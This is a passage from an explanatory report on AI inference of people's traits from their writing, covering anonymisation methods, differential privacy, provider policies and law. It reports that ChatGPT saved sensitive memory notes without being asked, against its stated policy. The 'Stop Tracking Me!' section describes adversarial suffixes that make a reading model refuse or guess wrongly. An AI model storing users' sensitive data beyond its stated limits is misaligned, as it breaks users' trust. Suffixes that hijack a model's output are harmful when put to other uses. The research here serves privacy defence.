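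Anyone who runs the loop on a commercial model has to send the company the very text they want to protect. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, did nearly as well as GPT-4, but it is too large for most home computers. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters to do all the work on the user's own machine. They tested it on 723 SynthPAI comments:

| Version of the text | Traits GLM-5 guessed correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
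|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 |
| Masked by Azure | 61.0% | 0.94 |
| Loop run with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 0.42 |

The small model hid more than the commercial one but also lost more of what people had written. At its most private setting, it scored lower for preserving meaning than Azure's masks in the earlier human study, although the two scores come from different judges and texts.

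Tuning a local rewriting model to make personal details vaguer can also let more explicit identifiers through. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, used small models to rewrite people's questions before sending them to a commercial chatbot. They tuned the models' instructions to get good answers while keeping the details vague enough to fit many people. With four of the six models, more explicit identifiers reached the chatbot after tuning. For one model, the share rose from 35% to 67%. The tuning had not counted explicit identifiers, so it did not penalize rewrites that kept them.

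### Rewriting only what the purpose does not need

The second version of the moon message failed because the editor didn't know what the message was for. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, built IntentAnony, a program that first identifies one or more purposes for a text, such as expressing oneself, sharing information or disclosing something sensitive. For each trait, it then lists the cues that support a guess and sets a limit on how much the text may reveal, on a five-step scale from almost unchanged to complete removal. Finally, it rewrites the cues that the text's purposes don't require. For a request to swap shifts, it should keep the dates and remove the mention of the moon.

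On Reddit profiles, IntentAnony reduced guessing accuracy from 65.0% to 35.3%, about the same as the adversarial loop (36.5%). It scored 0.92 for usefulness, compared with 0.79 for the loop. Ten human judges rated the two almost equally for privacy but preferred IntentAnony for keeping the meaning and sounding natural. The loop also used 2.8 times as many tokens. On SynthPAI, however, IntentAnony protected privacy less well, with 41.0% of guesses still correct compared with 33.4% for the loop.

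The comparison somewhat favours IntentAnony. Shen and colleagues removed texts whose purpose was unclear, which would be the hardest for their program. Methods that keep more of the original wording also get a higher usefulness score, even if readers don't care about the exact words.

### A suffix that makes the reader's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me!* combines more precise editing with an attempt to interfere with the model that will later read the text. To guide the editing, a small model first reads the text together with a question about the trait, and the program records which words the model weights most heavily just before answering. The editor receives these words and a step-by-step explanation of how someone could infer the trait.

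The other part adds a string of characters to the end of the text, chosen so that a model asked about the writer will begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The program finds the string by repeatedly replacing a few tokens at random and keeping each change that makes a refusal more likely. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers tested it only on open-weight models. The table shows how often two models guessed correctly on synthetic comments, with GPT-3.5 as the editor.

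| Defence | Llama-2-13B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| Adversarial loop | 29.9% | 39.0% |
| More precise editing | 24.4% | 28.4% |
| Suffix only | 4.4% | Not tested |
| Editing and suffix | 1.1% | Not tested |

The new method's more precise editing helps less when a better model does the editing. When GPT-4o did both the editing and the guessing, it guessed correctly 26.7% of the time after the new method and 25.7% after the ordinary loop.

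The 1.1% in the last row comes from counting every refusal as a success for the writer. *Stop Tracking Me!* reports that the figure rises to 14.1% if the person asking guesses at random whenever the model refuses. Some models ignore the suffix and answer anyway. For one of these, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers searched for a suffix that produced wrong answers instead of refusals, which reduced the model's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3% without any editing.

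The suffix works best against someone who feeds posts to a model without looking at them. Anyone who notices the string of odd characters at the end of a post can delete it, and all the original cues will still be there. A suffix found using three Llama models also worked on two newer Llama models, but a profiler can choose from many other models.

### What differential privacy would guarantee

All these defences were tested against particular guessers, and a better one might see through them. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit on what anyone could learn, including people with models that don't exist yet. It works by adding randomness. In the form used for rewriting, the rule is that for any two texts x and y, and any possible output z:

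probability that x becomes z ≤ e^ε × probability that y becomes z

The promise is stronger when the number ε (epsilon) is smaller. In the invented town where 2% of residents are Muslim, the odds that a random writer is Muslim are 1 to 49. If ε is 1 for the whole message, e^ε is about 2.7, so no rewritten message can raise the odds above 2.7 to 49, a probability of about 5%. If ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the rule would allow a reader to become almost certain that the writer is Muslim. The limit applies to one message, and the values of ε add up if the same person publishes more messages.

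A small ε greatly reduces readability because the rule covers every pair of texts. A message about fasting and a message about football must have nearly the same chance of producing any given output. So the output can depend only slightly on what the person wrote, and it can't preserve much of the meaning.

*Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short review whose writer says a product helped and asks readers not to share their name or email address. At an ε of 10, one method rewrote it as "I am being used by Asos." At an ε of 1,000, another method returned the review almost word for word, while a third produced a string of unrelated words. The same ε can have very different effects in practice, partly because some methods apply it to each token and others to the whole sentence. An ε of 10 per token can add up to 200 over a 20-token sentence.

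People don't want to use text like this. In *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) let 721 people choose between an original message about a health matter and four versions with different amounts of noise. When the noisy versions made little sense, people tended to choose less privacy. In *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026) surveyed 294 people and concluded that readers generally find such text unacceptable. They then trained one method on the participants' preferences, which made its output more coherent without weakening its protection in their tests. But in the survey, they ran that method with ε between 750 and 2,500. Even at 750, e^ε has more than 300 digits, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection.

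Another approach is to add noise to fewer words. *DP-IPI* (2026) changes only the indirect identifiers in clinical notes, and the notes remain about as useful as before. The privacy guarantee covers only the words the program picks out, so it depends on finding the cues, which masking failed to do. Leaving out the noise keeps text more useful but protects it less, according to *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (2025).

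### How well people do unaided

Most people don't have these tools and must rely on their own judgement. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each of 240 people in the United States four short SynthPAI comments and asked which of eight traits a model could infer. Participants spotted the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% expected from random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

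The researchers then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the trait. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the comments when given the same task. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal details, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments where it found something to change.

Most participants paraphrased, which usually left the cue in place. One comment said that people respected the writer more for driving them around, and a model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, but the model still inferred the correct job. Replacing a specific detail with a general one worked better. When a participant replaced the word "shakshuka" with a mention of a tomato and egg dish, the model could no longer infer that the writer came from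 Jerusalem.

In a sample of 124 rewrites, 37% of those that used paraphrasing worked, compared with 67% for generalisation and 71% for added ambiguity. Wang and colleagues tried to balance successes and failures in this sample, so the percentages are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each would work. People protecting their own posts also have a harder task than the participants did, because nobody tells them which trait their text reveals.

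### Better guessers, old copies and religious writing

A rewritten post that hides a trait from today's models may not hide it from stronger ones released later. When GRASP rewarded its model only for making a weak adversary guess wrongly, the model learned to disguise cues instead of deleting them. GLM-5, a stronger adversary, could still interpret many of the disguised cues. On a harder set of texts, it guessed correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalised every confident guess by the adversary, right or wrong. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn users not to treat even the better version as a guarantee of anonymity.

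The tests of the loop, GRASP, IntentAnony and *Stop Tracking Me!* all used the eight attributes from the original Reddit study, which did not include religion. Results vary so much between those attributes that their average is weak evidence about an untested one. In *Stop Tracking Me!*, the more precise editing reduced Llama-2-13B's accuracy at inferring location from 74% to 7%, but at inferring income only from 51% to 41%. GRASP would need new training data to protect health or political views, and presumably religion too.

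Rewriting also comes too late for anything already online. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues used were already in several large public copies of the site, which Reddit users can't edit. Changing an old post may draw attention to it, since anyone with a copy can compare the two versions and see what the writer wanted to hide.

Some messages make no sense without the words that reveal a trait. Suppose a woman asks other Catholics whether she should have her baby baptised although her husband objects. A rewriting program can't remove the references to baptism and the Church without removing her question. She can still leave out her town, her job and the baby's date of birth. Readers will know that she is Catholic, but they will find it harder to identify her.

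## What model providers can refuse, detect and forget

The company that runs a model can limit guesses about a writer's traits by training the model to refuse to make them, looking for users who profile people, and restricting what the model stores about its own users.

### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban users from classifying people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and list "profiling" and "inferring sensitive attributes" as examples.

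Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids inferring people's race, religion, political opinions, union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as images of their faces, but this clause doesn't cover guesses based on what people write. It closely follows a ban in the EU's AI Act, which OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* summarises for customers. The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

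Other clauses cover many of the harmful uses of such guesses. Anthropic forbids tracking people's online activities or communications without their consent, including by analysing data collected earlier. It also forbids discrimination, and compiling dossiers to harass, surveil or harm someone. Content moderation, journalism and aggregated analysis are exempt unless they serve one of the forbidden purposes.

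The difference matters most for harmless or borderline requests. The table applies the wording of each policy to five invented cases.

| Request | Does OpenAI allow it? | Does Anthropic allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A state contractor asks which exiles oppose their government | No | No, as surveillance |
| An employer asks which applicants are probably Muslim, in order to reject them | No | No, as discrimination |
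| A data company sells a list of people with their likely religions | No | Unclear, since the clause on selling profiles applies only if they serve another forbidden use |
| A researcher labels a forum's users by religion and publishes only the totals | Only with a special exception | Yes, as aggregated analysis |
| A writer asks what strangers could guess from the writer's own post | No, if read literally | Yes |

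OpenAI's ban on facial recognition databases has an exception for people who consent, but its ban on inferring sensitive attributes has none, which looks like an oversight. Read literally, the second ban would forbid adversarial anonymisation, in which a model guesses a writer's traits so that an editor can hide them. OpenAI is unlikely to close anyone's account for that, but the wording gives users little idea of which guesses would be penalised.

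Governments can get different terms. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some government customers if it considers the safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews national security and police uses case by case and rules out "mass domestic surveillance". The word "domestic" leaves unclear how far this promise protects people abroad, such as members of a diaspora.

### Why refusal is hard to get right

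A usage policy sets rules for users, but it doesn't by itself determine how a model responds. In the test by Panda and colleagues, GPT-5 almost always abstained from guessing, while GPT-4.1 Mini almost never did, although both came from the same company.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contained two rules that are difficult to reconcile for trait inference. A model must refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is online. But it should translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even if the text is sensitive. In one example, a user uploads an alumni directory, and the model should turn it into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that users who already have a text gain little from a new version of it.

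That reasoning doesn't work for trait inference, because someone who pastes in the message about the moon may not know the writer's religion, so the model's answer gives them new information. The rule limited the model to material drawn from the user's text, which would seem to exclude such a guess, but a request to classify posts by topic differs by only a few words from a request to classify their writers by faith, and a topic such as "Ramadan" may reveal the writer's religion. The argument also covers only one text at a time. A user with posts from 10,000 people could read them all and guess each writer's religion, but almost nobody would do that without a model.

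OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the editions and found them similar in practice. The "red lines", which include a ban on using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, did not change. The new edition puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private information when it explains the rules users can't override.

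Instead of training a model to refuse, a developer could try to keep it from learning to infer traits. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that developers often filter their training data to remove content related to forbidden uses, as OpenAI did with some erotic material for GPT-4. Developers have no such material to remove for trait inference, because models learn from ordinary writing which cues go with which people. A model that didn't know why the date of a religious feast can depend on the moon would also be less useful to the people who celebrate it.

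### Recognising a profiler

If a model doesn't refuse, its developer may still notice what the user is doing. Anthropic has a team that monitors use of its models and can warn users, slow their access or close their accounts. The surveillance accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic banned show that monitoring can catch even users who work for governments.

Profiling is hard to recognise because it consists of ordinary tasks. A profiler might ask a model to summarise some posts, translate a few of them, find out where someone works and put the results in a table. Recruiters and biographers make the same requests. The profiler differs in purpose, which the model may have no information about. OpenAI acknowledged in the Model Spec that a model often has too little context to identify misuse, and that its behaviour cannot easily prevent violations that depend on what users later do with its answers.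 OpenAI leaves many of these cases to monitoring.

Monitoring works best when it covers an account's activity over time. One request to summarise a stranger's posts is weak evidence of misuse, but the same request about hundreds of unrelated people is suspicious. Someone who profiles only an ex-partner leaves no such pattern, though the harm to that person can be severe.

Monitoring also has the same base-rate problem as profiling. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's 100 million users are profiling people, and that its monitor flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 profilers and about 100,000 other users, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would belong to a profiler. To find the profilers, human reviewers would have to read many innocent people's conversations, which could include questions about faith or health that those people would never ask in public. Banning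 a profiler also can't recover any lists they have already made.

None of these controls works on someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer has no account to close and can't see the requests. It can train the model to refuse before releasing it, but users can retrain the model or choose another. Bans therefore hinder people who depend on a company's best models, or who lack the skill to run their own, more than they hinder a well-equipped security service.

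### What ChatGPT remembers

Many chatbots now save short notes about their users, called memories, and draw on them in later conversations. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied the notes that ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, each with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. The participants used their GDPR right to request their data from OpenAI, then donated it to the researchers. Most lived in Europe or the United States, and 58 were men.

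The files record each time ChatGPT called the tool that saves memories. The researchers found 2,050 saved notes and traced each one to the message that prompted it. Only 84 of those messages, or 4%, contained an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. The researchers identified requests by searching for a list of phrases, so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

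Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare every note with the GDPR's definitions:

| Kind of data | Share of notes | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Any personal data | 28% | 91% |
| Special-category data | 7% | 54% |

Health was the most common special category. It appeared in 61% of the notes with special-category data, and 35% of participants had at least one note about their health.

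The participant percentages seem to leave out people without any notes, because 91% of all 80 participants would be 73 people, and ChatGPT had saved notes about only 65. If the percentages refer to those 65, about 35 people had special-category data in their notes, or 44% of all participants.

The labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers checked 100 notes by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o's labels agreed with theirs only 74% of the time on average. Errors on that scale could change the result a lot for a category that covers 7% of notes. The 54% figure is especially sensitive because one wrong label is enough to count a person as affected.

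Even so, the findings are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated policy. According to the documentation that Dash and colleagues cite, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as a user's race, religion or health, unless the user explicitly asks. About 144 of the 2,050 notes (7%) contained special-category data. Even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of those notes without being asked.

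GPT-4o rated 77% of the notes ChatGPT saved as stated or paraphrased from the user's messages, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. These shares cover notes on all subjects and could differ for religion or health. In one weakly supported case, someone asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user liked Nirvana. That mistake would be harmless, but similar reasoning could turn a request for Catholic prayers for a neighbour's funeral into a note that the user is Catholic.

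A note can do harm even if it only repeats what the user said. It turns a remark from a long conversation into a short statement that anyone with access to the account can find, such as a suspicious relative or a police officer who has seized the phone.

Dash and colleagues also trained models to reword questions before the user sends them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies to quit. They report that more than 94% of the reworded questions no longer attributed sensitive information to the user. The new wording removes the disclosure but leaves a strong cue, since many people who ask how to quit cannabis use it themselves. Rewording also changes the questions considerably. The models' average similarity to the original questions was between 0.38 and 0.59, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

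### Rules for remembering and forgetting

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on memory. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred about them, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. Under these rules, one request for Catholic prayers would not justify a note about the user's religion.

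The rules also limit where the model may repeat information. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. But OpenAI concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so ChatGPT may still be saving such notes.

In its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI promises not to process sensitive data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". This offers less protection than it might seem to, because it covers only guesses made from sensitive data. A model could infer someone's religion from their lunch plans, which hardly anyone would call sensitive.

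Users can read and delete the memories a model saves about them, which works well for a fact they mentioned once. An inferred trait is harder to erase. The Model Spec's new section also covers information that a model takes from earlier conversations, so the model may still have access to a conversation after the user deletes the note that came from it. Even if the user deletes both, the model can infer the trait again the next time they mention fasting.

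### Who has good reasons to infer traits

Refusing every request would also obstruct people trying to detect discrimination. In the main experiment by Pagan and colleagues, three language models chose posts for a news feed using only the posts' text. All three under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. The models' choices changed little when they also received engagement data and the authors' traits. A platform can therefore treat groups unequally without giving its ranking model anyone's race, and an auditor who doesn't know the authors' race can't measure the gap.

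Most such audits infer people's traits from their posts or profiles, but Pagan and colleagues had survey answers. They warn that inference is noisy and possibly circular. If a model associates political news with older writers and also prefers political news, an audit based on the model's guesses will make it appear to favour older writers, regardless of who wrote the posts. Researchers who can ask people about their traits should therefore ask them. Inference is easier to justify for old texts, or where a platform won't let researchers contact its users.

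Moderators sometimes need to judge whether a word is an insult or a joke between members of the same group, and knowing the writer's background can settle which it is. Chatbot users may want advice that fits their customs, such as a Ramadan meal plan that leaves out lunch. But the chatbot can plan meals around the fast without recording the user's religion, and it can ask if it needs to know more.

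A narrower rule could depend on whose traits the model infers and what happens to the answer. Parts of such a rule already exist. Anthropic exempts moderation and aggregated analysis. Under the new Model Spec, according to KIberblick, models should state their assumptions or ask the user when a matter is sensitive. OpenAI restricted the use of traits in political persuasion by letting models write a speech for a general audience but not a message aimed at a particular person or demographic group.

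Together, these measures would let a model tell people what their own writing reveals and help researchers calculate totals. The model would refuse to attach a protected trait to an identifiable person who had not agreed to it. However, a model can't verify whose text it has received, so anyone could paste in a colleague's message and claim to have written it. OpenAI noted the same problem with political persuasion, where users could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Limiting the number of writers would at least prevent mass profiling by this route, since nobody can plausibly claim to have written the posts of 500 people.

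## What the law says about inferred traits

Suppose a woman named Ellen Marsh posts the message about the moon publicly, under her own name. A company collects her posts, asks a language model to infer her religion and stores the answer, "Muslim, confidence 4 out of 5", next to her name. In the European Union, the company would almost certainly break the law unless Ellen had explicitly consented. In much of the United States, the company could probably infer her religion lawfully, but it could not use the result for every purpose. Chinese law restricts what companies may do with information about religion but restricts state bodies much less.

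### Why Article 9 covers guesses

The GDPR requires the company, like anyone who processes personal data, to have a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that Ellen's interests do not outweigh. Because the label concerns religion, the company must also meet one of the exceptions to Article 9's ban on processing such data. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions, so the company's commercial reasons for wanting the label do not satisfy Article 9.

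Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" religious beliefs, and the EU's Court of Justice reads that word broadly. Case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A name is not special-category data, but anyone who reads that a man's partner has a man's name can deduce his sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that allows this deduction counts as processing special-category data.

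In case C-252/21, decided on 4 July 2023, the Court applied similar reasoning to Meta, which linked Facebook users' visits to other websites with their accounts. If someone visits a gay dating site or a political party's site, collecting a record of the visit can fall under Article 9, whether or not Meta wanted to learn the person's sexual orientation or politics.

Data can count as sensitive under EU law even when the inference drawn from it is uncertain. In October 2024, in a case about an online pharmacy called Lindenapotheke, the EU's Court of Justice treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

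Taken literally, these rulings could turn almost any text into special-category data. Ellen's message would qualify as soon as she posted it, because a reader who knows about Ramadan can deduce her probable religion. The EU's data protection authorities were more cautious in their 2021 guidelines on targeting social media users. They said that a record of one or a few visits to a place of worship would generally not count by itself, but could count if a company combined it with other data or used it to infer the person's religion. A website that only hosts Ellen's message could rely on that distinction, unlike the company that asked for her religion.

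### What Ellen has made public

One exception in Article 9 covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". Anyone can read Ellen's posts, as the company would point out, but they mention only her lunch plans and don't state her religion.

In the Meta case, the Court asked whether users had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. Visiting a website doesn't meet that test. Ellen's post meets it for what she wrote about the lunches and the moon, but it is hard to see how it could for a belief she never mentioned. If she had written "As a Muslim", the exception would probably cover that statement, but the company would still need a legal basis under Article 6 to store it.

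Publicly disclosing a protected trait does not automatically allow companies to use other data about it. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems said at a public panel discussion that he was gay. In case C-446/21, decided on 4 October 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that this statement did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, collected outside its platform, to choose advertisements for him.

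None of these cases involved a label that a model had derived from public posts, so the company could still argue that its case is different. A court might treat some very clear cues, such as a photograph of someone in pilgrim's clothing in Mecca, as a statement of the person's religion. Ellen's message is much less clear, since some of her own colleagues may not know why the date depends on the moon.

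### When the guess is wrong

The Court said in the Meta case that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. Otherwise, a company could avoid the ban by making inaccurate guesses. If Ellen has lost her faith and keeps the fast only for her mother's sake, the company still can't argue that its label reveals nothing about her beliefs because it is false.

Ellen can also use the GDPR's general rules on accuracy to ask the company to correct or delete the label. The rules cover the label because the Court held in 2017, in the case of an Irish exam candidate, that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person. Asking for deletion would let her avoid telling the company what she does believe, which a correction would require.

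In a similar case in Austria, the postal company Österreichische Post used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity for political parties from social and demographic data. One man was offended to learn that it had linked him to a particular party, and sued for €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in May 2023, in case C-300/21, that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. Claimants must show that they suffered damage, though it need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Ellen could therefore claim for distress, but she would have to prove it.

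Someone who wants to contest an inferred label first has to find out that it exists. The GDPR requires a company that gets someone's data from another source to tell that person, normally within a month, but a company that profiles people unlawfully has little reason to disclose it. The law is even harder to enforce if the company has no office in the EU. In 2024, the Dutch authority fined the facial-recognition company Clearview €30.5 million for building a database from photographs that people had posted online. Clearview said that the GDPR did not apply to it.

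### The digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" would have stayed protected, but traits derived through profiling would not have. Under that draft, Ellen would have lost the protection described above.

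The European Commission removed a change to the scope of sensitive data under the GDPR before publishing its proposal, as the law firm Skadden notes in *Commission Proposes Significant Changes to EU Digital Rules* (2025). Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

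The rest of the proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The two sides can't start negotiating a final text until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

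Parliament may find this difficult. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments in October. Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out any compromise on data protection, while Salla, a conservative, wants real deregulation.

The governments' text matters for trait inference partly because a new article would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. The campaign group noyb, in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), says this would make almost any processing "in the context of AI" lawful. Cornelißen, in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), reads the article more narrowly, because companies would still have to weigh their interest against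 that of the people affected, who could object.

That dispute doesn't affect Ellen's case, because legitimate interest satisfies only Article 6. Cornelißen explains that the governments propose a narrower exception for special-category data that end up in training material by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers. The company that labelled Ellen set out to learn her religion, so this exception would not cover it.

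The duty to delete also addresses only leakage from training data, not inference from new messages.

The governments also rejected the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But Cornelißen describes a new rule under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient that cannot identify the people behind the data. That could matter to people who post under a pseudonym, and a recipient with access to an agent would find it harder to claim it cannot identify them.

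### Why the AI Act's ban does not reach text

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but only if they use biometric data. The act defines biometric data as data, such as facial images, that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.

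The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) gives the example of an illegal system that analyses the faces in people's social media photographs to infer their political orientation and send them targeted messages. The ban would not cover a system that inferred political orientation from the photographs' captions for the same purpose.

The guidelines discuss text more directly when they cover a separate ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. Inferring emotions from what someone writes does not involve biometric data, but inferring them from how the person types does. *Understanding the prohibitions in the AI Act* (2025), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, explains that sentiment analysis without biometric data is therefore not prohibited. By the same reasoning, the biometric ban would not cover a guess about Ellen's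 religion based on her words. The answer is less certain for a program that relied on writing style alone, because style, like typing, is arguably a behavioural characteristic. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final word.

The limit makes some sense for a ban aimed at cameras, since people can't leave their faces at home. It makes less sense as a judgement about which guesses do harm. The AI Act doesn't make text-based inference lawful, however. A practice outside its bans can still violate other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses. Several could apply to Ellen's label, depending on how someone used it:

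| EU rule | When it would apply to the label |
|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on social scoring | Someone scores Ellen on her behaviour or inferred characteristics, and she suffers unjustified treatment or treatment in an unrelated context |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | An employer uses the system to screen job applicants |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26 | An online platform uses the label to choose advertisements for her |
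| Political advertising regulation | A campaign uses the label to target her with online political advertisements |
| Employment Equality Directive | An employer treats her worse because of religion |

The rules for high-risk systems require measures such as documentation and human oversight. They do not yet protect people in practice, because a law in force since July 2026 postponed their start. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the Council gave the law its final approval in June.

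The advertising rule in the Digital Services Act is unusually strict because platforms may not use special-category data to profile people for advertisements even if they consent. But it applies only to online platforms and exempts most small ones. A company that sells a list of probable Muslims to a political party is not presenting advertisements on a platform, so the main obstacle to the sale is still Article 9 of the GDPR. The separate rule on political advertising has applied since October 2025.

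### American privacy laws and public posts

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Ellen's rights would depend largely on her state. Some state laws mention inferences, others mention only data that "reveal" a trait, and many states have no general privacy law.

| State | What its law covers | What Ellen could do |
|---|---|---|
| California | Inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone | Ask to see the label, and probably limit its use |
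| Colorado | Inferences that indicate traits such as religious beliefs | Insist that the company obtain her consent first, if the law applies to public posts |
| Virginia | Data "revealing" traits such as religious beliefs, without mentioning inferences | Argue that a guess "reveals" her religion |
| A state without a general privacy law | Nothing specific | Rely on federal law |

All three state laws exclude information that people have made public themselves. Ellen's posts would therefore fall outside them, but the label might not. California's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that if a person asks, a business must disclose inferences it has drawn about them from public information, even though it need not disclose the public information itself. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but they usually give such opinions weight. It is unclear whether Virginia's law covers these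 inferences.

California law treats religious beliefs and union membership as sensitive, but not political opinions. If the label had been "Republican", Ellen could have asked to see it, but she could not have used the right to limit the use of sensitive information.

American legislators have a constitutional reason to exempt public information from privacy laws. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a Vermont law violated freedom of speech by restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A company that profiles people from public posts could likewise argue that it is only analysing information and sharing its conclusions.

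### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's complaint against Gravy Analytics, the location-data company mentioned earlier, came close to treating trait inference itself as unfair. The FTC objected to how the company collected and sold data about people's movements, and also accused it of unfairly selling characteristics derived from that data, including religious viewpoints and political activities.

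The FTC's order, which became final in January 2025, bars Gravy from selling or using sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. It binds only that company, and because the case settled, no court tested the FTC's theory.

Ellen's case would be harder for the FTC. Gravy obtained location data from people who often didn't know their phones were supplying it, whereas Ellen chose to post. The company in her case would say that she could have avoided any injury by not posting. The FTC could answer that people often don't notice which of their words reveal a trait.

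Federal law is stricter when someone uses an inferred trait to make a decision about work or credit. A company that supplies reports on people for such decisions must follow reasonable procedures to make the reports as accurate as possible. In 2012 the people-search company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed profiles, drawn partly from social networks, to employers without following these rules.

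Spokeo also shows how hard it can be to sue over a wrong guess. Thomas Robins complained that his profile described him as a wealthy married father with a graduate degree, none of which was true. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that he could sue in federal court over a violation of the accuracy rules only if it had caused him a concrete injury. A lower court later found that he had described one. Ellen would also face the question of whether she had a concrete injury if the company had stored her label but nobody had acted on it.

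Since June 2024, a federal law has barred data brokers from selling sensitive data about Americans, including their religion, to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control.

### When an American government reads the posts

The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, gives people little protection against officials who read what they have published. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court did require a warrant for a week or more of phone location records, partly because such records can reveal political and religious associations. A lawyer could argue that having a model read ten years of someone's posts can reveal them too. But people choose to publish their posts, unlike their location records, and the Court described its ruling as narrow.

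The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing Ellen for her religion or opinions, but it is harder to use against the monitoring itself. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people objected to an army programme that gathered information on civilians' political activities, much of it from public meetings and the news. The Supreme Court dismissed their claim because they said only that the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking, not that it had harmed them in any specific way.

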